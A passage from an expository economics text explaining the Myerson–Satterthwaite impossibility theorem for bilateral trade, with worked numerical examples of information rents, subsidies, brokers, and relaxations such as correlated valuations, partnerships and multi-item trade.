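The same arithmetic helps explain a result about larger markets. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied m buyers and m sellers who trade at a price that balances their reported demand and supply. In any equilibrium, a trader's misreport is at most of order 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is at most of order 1/m². With ten times as many traders, the limit on misreports is ten times smaller and the limit on the loss is a hundred times smaller. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, had earlier studied a rule that gives only the buyers a reason to misreport. In their numerical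 examples, six traders on each side were enough to realise almost all the gains from trade. Bilateral trade is harder because a single buyer and a single seller have no competitors to limit their misreports.

A change in price is a pure transfer only if the seller receives every dollar that the buyer pays. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) deals with rules under which part of the buyer's payment goes to nobody. If the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $35, the total gain falls by $5, even though the item has gone to the person who values it more.

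### Trades that should not happen

Shading cannot cause a trade that destroys value, though it can prevent one that would create it. If the seller values the item more than the buyer does, b − s is negative, so a sale requires x + y to be negative too. This happens only if the seller asks for less than the item is worth to them or the buyer offers more than it is worth to them. For example, if a buyer with a valuation of $40 reports $60 to an honest seller with a valuation of $50, they trade at $55. The seller gains $5 and the buyer loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off than if the seller had kept the item.

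A buyer who understands the rule won't do this, since overbidding never benefits the buyer. Bad trades therefore come from traders who misjudge their own valuation or have another reason to want the sale, such as a commission. They can also come from reports that traders thought would never matter. For example, a seller who values the item at $90 and follows the linear formula asks $85, which is safe against equilibrium buyers. But if an honest buyer values the item at $87, it sells for $86. The seller loses $4, the buyer gains $1, and the item goes to the person who values it less.

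## Can any trading rule make honesty pay and still complete every worthwhile trade?

Shading costs the pair $2.60 per meeting in the running example. A designer could try to recover that money by changing the weights in the price formula or letting the traders haggle for several rounds. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine every possible change. Every equilibrium of every trading procedure has the same outcome as some rule under which both traders report honestly, so if no such rule completes every worthwhile trade, no procedure does.

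### A broker who shades for the traders

The proof uses a broker who asks both traders for their valuations and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. A seller who lies to this broker only makes the broker play the strategy of a seller with some other valuation, which the seller had no reason to play without the broker, so Myerson compares the lie to lying to oneself.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the principle, from 1973. Five sets of researchers, including Myerson, independently extended it to cases where honesty is the best strategy only on average.

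In an example from Myerson's lecture, the seller values the item at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $20 or $100, with each value equally likely. A sale is worthwhile unless the $80 seller meets the $20 buyer, and completing every worthwhile sale would yield an average gain of $35 per meeting. Under the split-the-difference rule, a $0 seller who reports honestly to an honest buyer earns $10 or $50, which is $30 on average. A $0 seller who claims $80 loses the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer for $90, which is $45 on average, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

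Myerson finds three equilibria of this reporting game, and each has an honest rule with the same outcomes.

| What traders do under split-the-difference | Honest rule with the same outcomes | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| The seller always reports $80 and the buyer is honest | Sell at $90 if the buyer reports $100 | $30 |
| The buyer always reports $20 and the seller is honest | Sell at $10 if the seller reports $0 | $30 |
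| $0 sellers and $100 buyers each lie 60% of the time | The broker falsifies 60% of such reports, then splits the difference | $20 |

In the last row, honesty is a trader's best choice because the broker already does the right amount of lying.

The best honest rule differs from all of these. Under it, a $0 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $50. If only one of them is that eager, they trade five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant trader with no profit. Because the broker refuses one such sale in six, a $0 seller expects $33.33 from honesty and exactly the same from claiming $80, so lying no longer pays. The refusals reduce the pair's average gains from $35 to $33.33 per meeting. Myerson shows that no equilibrium of any procedure loses fewer worthwhile trades.

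### What the principle leaves open

The table contains an honest rule that realises $20, while traders who lie under split-the-difference can realise $30, so making people honest does not in itself improve the outcome. For any dishonest equilibrium, the principle guarantees an honest rule that is exactly as good, which makes it useful mainly for finding out what is possible. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, calls it a "testing device".

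The honest rule may also have other equilibria besides the honest one. The Royal Swedish Academy points out that the principle does not deal with this, and that researchers in a separate field, implementation theory, look for rules whose equilibria are all good. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava modified the sealed-offer game so that every equilibrium reaches the second-best.

Lecture notes from Ohio State University list two further assumptions, that honest rules cost nothing to run and that the broker sticks to the rule even after learning both valuations. The second is demanding. In the running example, Myerson and Satterthwaite's honest rule requires a gap of $25 between the two valuations, so a $40 seller and a $60 buyer do not trade, although the broker now knows that a sale would be worth $20 to them. If traders had expected the broker to allow such sales anyway, they would have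 reported differently.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the broker knows the prior, because otherwise the broker cannot work out what each trader would have done. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) considers traders who know the prior and a broker who does not. The broker can toss a coin to choose which trader makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer shades the offer, but uses knowledge that the broker lacks. Hartline shows that this procedure does reasonably well under every prior, while no single honest rule can guarantee any fixed share of the second-best gains under all of them.

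A *revelation gap* is what a designer loses by insisting on honest rules. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) finds one in a simpler problem, where a seller knows nothing about the market except the valuation of one past buyer. As Hartline describes the solution, the seller sets a price of 0.824 times that valuation, and a new buyer must accept or refuse it before seeing it. A buyer who knows the market accepts if their own valuation is at least 0.824 times the average, so the price they respond to reflects an average the seller doesn't know. For a standard class of priors without heavy tails, this guarantees at least 77 per cent of the revenue of a seller who knows the prior, while honest rules cannot guarantee more than about 65 per cent.

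A designer who knows the prior loses nothing by considering only honest rules, and that is the setting of the impossibility theorem.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Vickrey had already found that no unsubsidised rule can be both truthful in every case and efficient. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet weakened the demand for honesty, asking only that it pay on average, and found rules that were efficient and needed no subsidy. Under those rules, however, some traders who knew their own valuation would expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether participation could be voluntary as well. Their theorem takes the standard model, with independent private valuations and risk-neutral traders, and adds two conditions:

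- Each valuation has a continuous probability density that is positive everywhere in its range.
- The two ranges overlap by more than a single point.

Under these conditions, no voluntary, unsubsidised trading rule can make honesty each trader's best choice on average and still complete every worthwhile trade and no others. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure can achieve that outcome either.

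The theorem is strong because it places weak conditions on the mechanism. Honest reporting has to be optimal, participation worthwhile and the budget balanced only on average, yet no mechanism can achieve the first-best.

### Information rent

The proof depends on what traders could earn by imitating each other. Suppose an efficient and honest rule exists for the running example, and compare a seller at $40 with a seller at $41. The $41 seller sells in 59 per cent of meetings. If the $40 seller reported $41, they would receive the same payments and give up the item equally often, but the item is worth a dollar less to them, so they would earn 59 cents more per meeting than the $41 seller. Honesty must be at least as profitable as this lie, so the $40 seller's honest profit must be at least 59 cents higher than the $41 seller's.

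Conversely, a $41 seller who reported $40 would sell in 60 per cent of meetings, as the $40 seller does, but would earn 60 cents less on average. For that lie not to pay, the honest profits of the two sellers can differ by at most 60 cents. The difference is therefore between 59 and 60 cents, and with smaller steps between valuations the two limits meet. As a seller's valuation falls, expected profit rises at a rate per dollar equal to the probability of a sale.

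This reasoning never mentions the price formula. Once we know how often each seller sells, honesty determines how fast profit changes with the seller's valuation, and only the starting level is left for the designer to choose. That level is the expected profit of the seller at $100, who is the worst placed, and voluntary participation means that it cannot be below zero. Adding up the steps from $100 down to s gives a minimum expected profit of

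(100 − s)²/200

for a seller with valuation s. The seller at $80 must expect at least $2, the seller at $40 at least $18, and the seller at $0 at least $50. Economists call this profit an information rent. The broker has to leave it to well-placed traders because they could otherwise gain by posing as traders who are worse placed.

But (100 − s)²/200 is also the total expected gain from trade when the seller's valuation is s, so an efficient and honest rule must give sellers the whole gain from their trades. By the same argument, it must give a buyer with valuation b at least the whole gain from the buyer's trades, b²/200. Averaged over all valuations, the seller and the buyer must each receive $16.67 per meeting, or at least $33.33 between them, but efficient trade creates only $16.67.

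### The subsidy

The shortfall of $16.67 per meeting is the smallest subsidy that would make an efficient, honest and voluntary rule possible. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which Hartline describes for this case, uses exactly this amount. The item sells whenever the buyer's report is higher, the buyer pays the seller's report, and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller reports $30 and the buyer reports $70, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $70, and the broker pays the $40 difference. The broker therefore loses an amount equal to the entire gain from every trade. Neither trader has any reason to lie, because neither can change the price they face.

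The same accounting gives the subsidy for any priors. Let F_S(t) be the probability that the seller's valuation is below t, and F_B(t) the probability that the buyer's is below t. The product

[1 − F_B(t)] F_S(t)

is the chance that t lies between the two valuations, with the buyer's higher. Summing it over every t gives the first-best gains, because a pair with a gap of $40 counts once for each of the 40 dollars in the gap. An efficient rule has the seller at t sell with probability 1 − F_B(t), and honesty adds that amount to the rent of every seller below t. Sellers are therefore owed the sum of these products for every t up to the seller's highest possible valuation. Buyers are owed the sum for every t from the buyer's lowest possible valuation upwards. Every dollar between those two limits counts twice, but trade produces it only once. The required subsidy is therefore

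∫ [1 − F_B(t)] F_S(t) dt

from the buyer's lowest valuation to the seller's highest. In the running example this is the integral of (1 − t/100)(t/100) from 0 to 100, which is $16.67.

If the ranges overlap only slightly, the subsidy is small. With sellers between $0 and $100 and buyers between $90 and $190, it is $9.02 per meeting, compared with first-best gains of about $90. If buyers start at $100, the ranges don't overlap, and a fixed price of $100 completes every sale without a subsidy. The theorem applies when the ranges overlap because both traders are then uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile.

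Myerson relates this to Ronald Coase's argument that, without transaction costs, free trade would move property to whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. Information rents are a transaction cost that traders cannot avoid by writing a better contract. The Royal Swedish Academy applies the point to privatisation. If a government sells an asset to the firm that values it less, it cannot count on resale to correct the mistake, so it matters who gets the asset first.

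### Virtual valuations and the second-best rule

Because the first-best is unattainable, the designer can look for the rule with the largest expected gains among those that make honesty pay, keep participation voluntary and need no subsidy. To find it, the designer must know how each possible sale affects the budget once rents are included.

Suppose the running example has a hundred sellers, one at each whole dollar, and a rule lets the $40 seller make one more sale. The broker must pay $40 for the item. It must also pay another dollar to each of the 40 sellers with lower valuations to keep them honest, because the extra sale makes posing as the $40 seller more profitable. The sale costs the broker $80 in total. Similarly, one more purchase by a $70 buyer brings in $70, but each of the 30 buyers with higher valuations must pay a dollar less, so the broker gains only $40.

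These adjusted figures are the traders' virtual valuations. In general they are

seller: s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)

buyer: b − [1 − F_B(b)]/f_B(b)

where f_S and f_B are the probability densities. In the running example they come to 2s and 2b − 100. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that an honest, voluntary and unsubsidised rule can carry out a given pattern of trades if and only if the pattern meets two requirements. Sellers with higher valuations must not sell more often, nor buyers with higher valuations buy less often. And the buyer's virtual valuation, averaged over all the trades, must be at least the seller's.

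With uniform priors, the second requirement is that 2b − 100 − 2s averages at least zero across trades, so **the buyer's valuation must exceed the seller's by at least $50 on average when they trade**. Efficient trade fails this requirement because its average gap is only $33.33.

The requirement also explains several figures from earlier sections. In the linear equilibrium, the step equilibrium with offers of $40 and $60, and the equilibrium in which everyone expects $50, the worst-placed traders expect no profit and the average gap between the two valuations in a completed sale is exactly $50. The gains from trade are therefore $50 times the chance of a sale. The chances are 28.1, 27 and 25 per cent respectively, and the gains are $14.06, $13.50 and $12.50. Among rules like these, the one that completes the most sales produces the largest gains.

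To complete as many sales as possible, the designer should accept trades with large gaps first. A trade with a gap of $80 contributes $60 to the budget, which can pay for trades with gaps below $50. A trade with a gap of $40 uses up $20 of it, and one with a gap of $10 uses up $80 while creating far less value. So the second-best rule sets a minimum gap g and lowers it until the budget is exhausted. With a minimum of g, the average gap among those who trade is

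g + (100 − g)/3

and this equals $50 when g is $25. The linear equilibrium of the split-the-difference rule completes exactly these trades, so it attains the second-best.

At this point, one more sale with a gap of $25 would add $25 to the gains from trade and cost the budget $50. The first dollar of outside subsidy would therefore add only 50 cents to the gains, and later dollars would add less. Moving from the second-best to the first-best would recover the missing $2.60 but require a subsidy of $16.67 per meeting.

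For other priors, Myerson and Satterthwaite weight the rent terms by a number α between 0 and 1, and the item sells if

s + αF_S(s)/f_S(s) ≤ b − α[1 − F_B(b)]/f_B(b)

Setting α to 0 gives efficient trade, which the broker can't afford. Raising α excludes more of the sales that lose the broker the most money, and the second-best rule uses the α at which the budget just balances, which is one third in the running example. The method works if each side's virtual valuation rises with its true valuation. This can fail if the prior has few sellers with low valuations and then a dense cluster with higher ones, because F_S/f_S drops sharply where the cluster begins. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that the techniques Myerson developed for auctions can handle such priors.

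### A broker who wants a profit

Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the only channel through which the buyer and seller can trade, and who maximizes profit rather than serving the traders. This broker keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives, but must still leave both traders enough of the gains from trade that honest reporting is in their interest.

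This broker wants exactly the trades in which the buyer's virtual valuation exceeds the seller's. In the running example that means 2b − 100 ≥ 2s, so the buyer must value the good at least $50 more than the seller does. The broker charges the buyer s + 50 and pays the seller b − 50. If the seller values the good at $10 and the buyer values it at $80, they trade, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $30, and the broker keeps $30.

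Honesty is each trader's best choice whatever the other reports, because a trader's own report doesn't affect the price they face. If the $10 seller reported $25, the sale would still go through and the seller would still receive $30. If they reported $35, the gap between the reports would be only $45, so the sale would fail and they would lose a $20 profit. For other priors, the broker charges the buyer the lowest valuation the buyer could have reported and still bought the item, and pays the seller the highest valuation the seller could have reported and still sold it.

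The same scheme works for any minimum gap g if the buyer pays s + g and the seller receives b − g. Setting g to zero gives the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, and raising g moves money from the traders to the broker.

| Minimum gap | Meetings that end in a sale | Gains from trade | Broker's average profit | Traders' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0% | $16.67 | −$16.67 | $33.33 |
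| $10 | 40.5% | $16.20 | −$8.10 | $24.30 |
| $25 | 28.1% | $14.06 | $0 | $14.06 |
| $40 | 18.0% | $10.80 | $3.60 | $7.20 |
| $50 | 12.5% | $8.33 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| $60 | 8.0% | $5.87 | $3.73 | $2.13 |

At $25, the broker breaks even on average but not in every sale. If the valuations are $10 and $90, the buyer pays $35 and the seller receives $65, so the broker loses $30. The broker recovers such losses on sales where the valuations are less than $50 apart.

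A broker who moves from breaking even to maximising profit earns $4.17 per meeting and costs the traders $9.90. The remaining $5.73 is lost because sales with gaps between $25 and $50 no longer happen. The same sales fail in Crawford's model of over-optimistic level-1 traders, who shade so much that they also need a gap of $50, but here everybody reports honestly. Honest reports to a broker are therefore no evidence that a market is working well.

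According to *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026), researchers did little with this model until 2025, when Hajiaghayi and colleagues began to study how much of the first-best gains from trade remains when the broker seeks a profit.

### Valuations with nothing in between

The theorem requires a positive density across each trader's whole range, and Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example showing that it can fail otherwise. The seller values the item at $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at $0 or $3, with each value equally likely. A sale is worthwhile only if the $1 seller meets the $3 buyer. The broker fixes a price of $2, and the item sells if both agree. The $1 seller and the $3 buyer accept and gain a dollar each if they meet, while the $4 seller and the $0 buyer refuse. Neither trader can gain by lying, both take part voluntarily, no subsidy is needed, and every worthwhile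 trade happens.

This works because the $1 seller gains nothing by misreporting. No seller has a valuation between $1 and $4, such as $2.50, so the only false valuation the $1 seller could report is $4. A seller who reports $4 never sells, so the broker doesn't have to pay the $1 seller more than $1 to report honestly.

Now suppose that each trader has a 1 per cent chance of being unusual, with a valuation anywhere between $1 and $4 for the seller and between $0 and $3 for the buyer. An efficient rule must let a seller at $2.90 sell to the $3 buyer, who turns up in nearly half of all meetings. The $1 seller could pose as the $2.90 seller and sell nearly half the time at a price of at least about $2.90. To prevent this, the broker must leave the $1 seller an expected profit of almost a dollar. Similarly, the $3 buyer could pose as a buyer at $1.10 and must also expect almost a dollar. The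 $1 seller and the $3 buyer each turn up about half the time, so these profits come to about $1 per meeting, while trade creates only about 50 cents. Making the unusual traders rarer does not solve this, because the rule must still serve them and ordinary traders could still pose as them.

The impossibility theorem applies in full again, but the loss is small. If the broker ignores the unusual traders and keeps the price at $2, the pair loses less than a fifth of a cent per meeting out of gains of about 50 cents. An efficient rule would recover that loss, but it would need a subsidy of about 50 cents. The theorem rules out perfect efficiency, and the size of the unavoidable loss depends on the priors.

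The theorem's conclusion can still hold when valuations come in steps, as Myerson's example with sellers at $0 or $80 shows. An efficient equilibrium does exist in a similar example from Possajennikov and Saran, with sellers at $10 or $70 and buyers at $30 or $90. The outcomes differ because Myerson's $0 seller gains $40 on average by claiming $80 and only $35 by being honest, even if the broker lets the reluctant trader just break even. The $10 seller in the other example gains $30 on average either way.

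Real prices come in whole cents, so it matters how often the impossibility applies when each trader has only a few possible valuations. In *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, Othman and Sandholm used a computer to test, for each prior, whether any payments satisfy all the conditions. When the seller's valuation was 0 or 2, the buyer's was 1 or 3, and the probabilities were drawn at random, an efficient rule existed in about 85 per cent of 30,000 cases.

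That share fell quickly as the number of possible valuations grew. With randomly drawn probabilities, an efficient rule existed for 97 per cent of priors when each trader had three possible valuations, but for 0.1 per cent when each had ten. When the probabilities followed independent bell curves, the share at ten valuations was still 32 per cent, though Othman and Sandholm found that in many of those cases a worthwhile trade was unlikely. With evenly spread valuations, the case closest to the running example, an efficient rule existed with up to four valuations on each side but not with five or more.

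Othman and Sandholm describe the subsidies needed in the remaining cases as relatively small. With valuations spread evenly from $0 to $100, the subsidy was $1.70 per meeting when each side had five possible valuations and $11.90 when each had twenty. A subsidy of $11.90 is small compared with the item's maximum value of $100, but the gains from trade in that model average at most $16.67 per meeting.

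## Which condition can be relaxed so that trade is both honest and efficient?

Relaxing one of the theorem's conditions may allow a rule that makes trade both honest and efficient. A designer can pay a subsidy or make participation compulsory. The conditions on valuations, ownership and the number of traders depend on the market, and some markets don't meet them.

### Paying a subsidy

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which the buyer pays the seller's report and the seller receives the buyer's, applies Vickrey's pricing to a single pair. To check that honesty is best in every case, take a seller at $30 facing a buyer who reports t:

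- If t is above $30, an honest seller sells and gains t − 30. Any other report below t brings exactly the same gain, and a report above t loses the sale.
- If t is below $30, an honest seller keeps the item. The only lie that changes anything is a report below t, which sells the item for less than it is worth to the seller.

Honesty is therefore at least as good for the seller as any lie, whatever t is, and the same reasoning applies to the buyer. But the mechanism runs a deficit equal to the whole gain from trade.

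A fixed entry fee would recover part of the deficit without tempting anyone to lie, because it doesn't depend on the reports. Ausubel and colleagues, following Steven Williams, show that for any priors, every honest and efficient rule gives the traders the same expected gains as Vickrey's pricing with some pair of fixed fees. So an unsubsidised rule exists only if the highest fees that the worst-placed traders would accept add up to at least the expected gains from trade. In the running example, the seller at $100 and the buyer at $0 expect no gain, so the fees must be zero. If sellers range from $0 to $100 and buyers from $90 to $190, the seller at $100 and the buyer at $90 each expect to gain $40.50. The broker can collect $81 towards a deficit of about $90, which leaves the $9.02 subsidy we found earlier.

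Vickrey doubted that the full scheme could ever be justified, because taxes are costly to collect and distort other markets. In the running example, the subsidy recovers only $2.60 of lost gains, so it is worth paying only if raising a dollar of tax wastes less than about 16 cents.

The scheme is also open to collusion. Vickrey noticed that a misreport that doesn't help the trader who makes it can improve the terms for others. Suppose a seller who values the item at $70 and a buyer who values it at $30 agree to report $0 and $100. The buyer pays nothing, the seller receives $100, and each is $30 better off. The broker loses $100, and the item goes to the buyer, who values it $40 less than the seller does. The pair doesn't need to enforce the agreement, since neither could do better by changing only their own report.

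### Making participation compulsory

In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoid the deficit by basing payments on what traders believe about each other. Each participant receives the expected benefit that their report brings to everyone else, and the others pay for it, so the payments always add up to zero. Narahari (2012) gives the proof in *Bayesian Mechanisms*.

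In the running example, a buyer who raises their report by a dollar takes the item from one more seller in every hundred, a seller who values it at about b. The expected harm is b/100 dollars, so the buyer's payment should rise at that rate, which adds up to b²/200. Similarly, a seller's receipts should fall by s/100 for each extra dollar reported. Adding a fixed sum doesn't change anyone's incentives, so we can choose one that treats both sides alike:

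payment from buyer to seller = 25 + (b² − s²)/200

The buyer pays this amount whether or not the item changes hands. If the seller values the item at $30 and the buyer at $70, it sells for $45. If the seller values it at $70 and the buyer at $30, the buyer pays $5 and does not get the item. When the formula gives a negative number, the seller pays the buyer.

A buyer at $70 who reports r expects a gain of 70r/100 − r²/200 − 8.33. That is largest at r = 70, where it is $16.17, compared with $14.17 for a report of $50. The traders' expected gains are

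buyer: b²/200 − 8.33

seller: (100 − s)²/200 − 8.33

Buyers who value the good below about $41 and sellers who value it above about $59 would therefore rather stay out. A buyer at $0 and a seller at $100 each lose $8.33. In effect, the scheme is Vickrey's pricing with an entry fee of $8.33 a side, and the two fees cover the $16.67 deficit. A different fixed sum would only move the losses from one side to the other.

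If these traders can leave, the scheme stops working for those who remain. Once every seller who values the good above $59 has left, a buyer who values it at $80 does best to report about $59, because a higher report raises the payment without making a sale more likely.

Trade can be both honest and efficient if the traders commit to the scheme before either knows their valuation. At that point each expects to gain $8.33 from it, against $7.03 in the linear equilibrium, so both would sign up. A court must then enforce the agreement, because some traders will want to back out once they learn their valuations. For example, a buyer who turns out to value the item at $10 owes about $8.83 on average for a one-in-ten chance of getting it.

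### When only one valuation is private

Suppose everybody knows the seller's valuation is $30, but the buyer's is private. If the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, any buyer with a valuation above $30 offers $30, or a cent more, and the seller accepts. Every worthwhile sale happens, and the buyer takes the whole gain. This case also passes the fee test, because a seller with only one possible valuation would pay a fee equal to the whole expected gain of $24.50, which is what Vickrey's pricing costs.

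The outcome depends on who makes the offer. Consider a seller who values the item at $30 and knows only that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the seller names the price, she asks $65. The item then sells in 35 per cent of meetings instead of the efficient 70, and a quarter of the possible gains from trade are lost.

This remedy also requires that what one trader knows doesn't affect the item's worth to the other. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a used car and is equally likely to value it at any amount between $0 and $100. The car is worth 50% more to the buyer, so every sale would be worthwhile. But at a price of $60, only sellers who value their cars below $60 accept. Those cars are worth an average of $30 to the sellers and $45 to the buyer, who would lose $15 on average. The buyer would also lose on average at every other price, so nothing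 sells. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other mechanism does better here, and that efficient trade would require the car to be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

### When the ranges do not overlap

If every buyer values the item more than every seller does, every sale can go through at a single price between the sellers' highest value and the buyers' lowest, as in the earlier example where buyers' values start at $100. But someone has to set that price, and Loertscher and Marx (2024) show in *Bargaining among partners* that trade can still be inefficient if one trader has most of the bargaining power.

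Suppose sellers range from $0 to $100 and buyers from $100 to $200, and the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller at $50 asks $125, because the higher price more than makes up for losing a quarter of the buyers. Averaged over all sellers, a quarter of the sales fail and $12.50 of the $100 expected gain is lost, even though both traders know a sale is worthwhile. With these priors, the buyers' range would have to start at $200 for bargaining power not to matter. Loertscher and Marx suggest that insurers and hospitals may have a gap that wide. Negotiations break down in some retail and media markets, so a model without private information fits them badly.

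### When valuations move together

McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, argue that information rents are an artefact of assuming independent valuations. If a trader's valuation gives information about the other's, a broker can use side bets to make lying expensive. They show that an efficient solution exists for one buyer and one seller, under conditions on how the valuations are linked. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, write out the payments.

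Suppose the seller's valuation is equally likely to be anything within $20 of the buyer's, so a buyer who values the item at $60 expects the seller to value it between $40 and $80. If the buyer's report is at least the seller's, the item sells and the seller receives the amount the buyer reported, which gives the seller no reason to lie. The buyer pays that amount and must also bet $10 in advance that the sale will go through, getting $20 back if it does. An honest buyer has a one-half chance of a sale, so the bet is fair.

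If the buyer who values the good at $60 reports $50, only sellers between $40 and $50 will trade, a quarter of the total. The buyer saves $10 on each of those sales, or $2.50 on average across all sellers, but now gets back only $5 on average from a $10 bet. The lie therefore costs the buyer $2.50 on average. In general, underreporting by d dollars costs the buyer d²/40 dollars on average.

A buyer whose valuation really is $50 would find the same bet fair, because that buyer expects the seller's valuation to be between $30 and $70. The bet works because the two buyers hold different beliefs about the seller. If valuations were independent, both buyers would hold the same beliefs, and any bet on the seller's valuation would have the same expected value for both.

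The rule rewards honest reporting, completes every worthwhile trade and breaks even on average. The seller gets the whole expected gain of $5 per meeting, though a fixed payment to the buyer could share it. But the buyer loses $10 in the half of meetings that end without a sale, and may refuse to pay once the outcome is known. The broker is $10 short in every sale and has to recover the money from the buyers in meetings without one.

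The size of the bet also depends on exactly how beliefs change with valuations, which a broker is unlikely to know. The stake is the square of the chance of a sale, divided by the amount that chance falls when the buyer's valuation rises by a dollar. Here it is 0.25/0.025, or $10. If an extra dollar lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the stake for the same item would be $250. As valuations approach independence, the stake grows without limit.

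Satterthwaite and colleagues extended the scheme to markets with several buyers and sellers and compared it with a simple auction. In that auction the broker sets the highest price at which supply equals demand. Sellers have no reason to misreport, but buyers report less than their true valuations. The table gives their results for normally distributed valuations with a standard deviation of $10.

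| Traders on each side | Expected gains from trade | Share lost in the simple auction | Buyer's loss under the bets if they don't trade | Largest possible deficit under the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $13.27 | 7.9% | $5.71 | $18.74 |
| 4 | $29.01 | 1.6% | $4.02 | $39.01 |
| 8 | $60.81 | 0.26% | $3.17 | $79.84 |
| 16 | $124.60 | 0.06% | $2.72 | $161.95 |

With sixteen traders on each side, the bets recover about 8 cents of gains in total, but half the buyers lose $2.72 each and the broker needs a reserve larger than the market's total gains from trade. The simple auction seems clearly better, except perhaps in the smallest markets.

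### Sharing ownership

So far, one trader has started out owning the whole item and the other none of it. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) study partners who each own a share and want to transfer the whole item to one of them.

Suppose two partners own half a business each, and their valuations of the whole are independent and evenly spread between $0 and $100. A partner who values it at $90 will probably buy and would like to understate their valuation. A partner at $10 will probably sell and would like to overstate it. A partner at $50 is as likely to buy as to sell, so neither lie is attractive, and the broker doesn't have to pay this partner for honesty. The partner at $50 also has the least to gain from the deal, so if this partner is willing to take part, partners with any other valuation will be too.

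We can apply the fee test again. Under Vickrey's pricing, the partner with the higher valuation gets the business and the other receives a payment equal to the winner's report. Each partner ends up with an amount equal to the higher valuation, which averages $66.67, and the broker pays out $66.67 on average. A half-owner who values the business at $50 expects $62.50 from this and would keep a half share worth $25 by refusing, so the largest acceptable fee is $37.50. Two such fees raise $75, which covers the broker's average payout. For a partner with share r, the largest acceptable fee is 50 − 50r².

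| Ownership | Largest total fees | Left after paying $66.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | $75.00 | $8.33 |
| 70–30 | $71.00 | $4.33 |
| 80–20 | $66.00 | −$0.67 |
| 90–10 | $59.00 | −$7.67 |
| 100–0 | $50.00 | −$16.67 |

The last row is the ordinary sale of an item, which needs a subsidy to be efficient. Cramton and colleagues find that two partners with these valuations can dissolve their partnership efficiently if neither owns more than 79 per cent. They also prove that an equal partnership can dissolve efficiently if all the partners' valuations come from the same prior, whatever that prior is.

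For partners with nearly equal shares, a simple auction is enough. Both submit a sealed bid for the whole business, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average bid. In equilibrium a partner bids two thirds of their valuation plus $16.67. If the valuations are $80 and $60, the bids are $70 and $56.67, and the winner pays $31.67 instead of the $35 they would pay if both bid honestly. Misreporting changes the price, but the partner who values the business more still gets it because both bid by the same formula. A buyer and a seller misreport in opposite directions, which is why their misreports prevent some sales. The auction works only if neither partner owns more than about 58 per cent. Above that, the larger owner would refuse to take part without a side payment, because the auction treats the partners as equal owners.

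Many partnership agreements use a different procedure, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues point out that this can give the asset to the partner who values it less. With the valuations above, a partner who values the whole asset at $80 does best to name a price based on $65 for the whole. A partner who values it at $70 then buys, and the asset is worth $10 less to its new owner than it would have been to the other partner.

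The result depends on bargaining power as well as ownership. Loertscher and Marx show that when the two partners' ranges overlap, efficiency requires equal bargaining power but not equal shares.

### When wealth changes what an item is worth

The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader however many they have. That may be far from true when the good is a house or a business, since richer people are usually willing to pay more. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can be possible when this assumption fails.

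In the simplest example, owning the item raises the value of each of a trader's dollars by a percentage that only the trader knows. Suppose the seller has $300 and the buyer has $100. A broker holds a lottery for the item and all $400, and the seller wins with probability 0.75 and the buyer with probability 0.25, in proportion to the money they brought. If the item adds 20 per cent for the seller, keeping it is worth 1.2 × 300 = 360, and the lottery is worth 0.75 × 1.2 × 400, also 360. If it adds 50 per cent for the buyer, the lottery is worth 0.25 × 1.5 × 400 = 150, compared with 100 for staying out. The broker doesn't ask for reports, so nobody can profit by lying.

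Efficiency here has the weaker meaning that no other arrangement would make one trader better off without harming the other. The person with the lower percentage may still win the item. The price no longer cancels out of the total gain, so we can't compare this result with the $16.67 in the running example.

Garratt and Pycia's general result covers risk-averse traders and a broker who randomises over less drastic outcomes. They prove that efficient trade is possible for every division of the initial money except possibly one, if the traders' preferences don't depend too much on their private information. As preferences approach the standard model, the amount of private information the result allows shrinks towards zero. The result therefore matters most for items that are valuable relative to the traders' wealth, and probably very little for a $40 sale.

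### Trading two items

Efficient trade can also become possible when there are two items. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two traders who each have separate private valuations for item A, item B and the pair. They find that whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns what and whether the items are worth more together or apart.

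| | One trader owns both | Each trader owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Worth more together | Never efficient | Efficient for some priors |
| Worth less together | Efficient for some priors | Never efficient |

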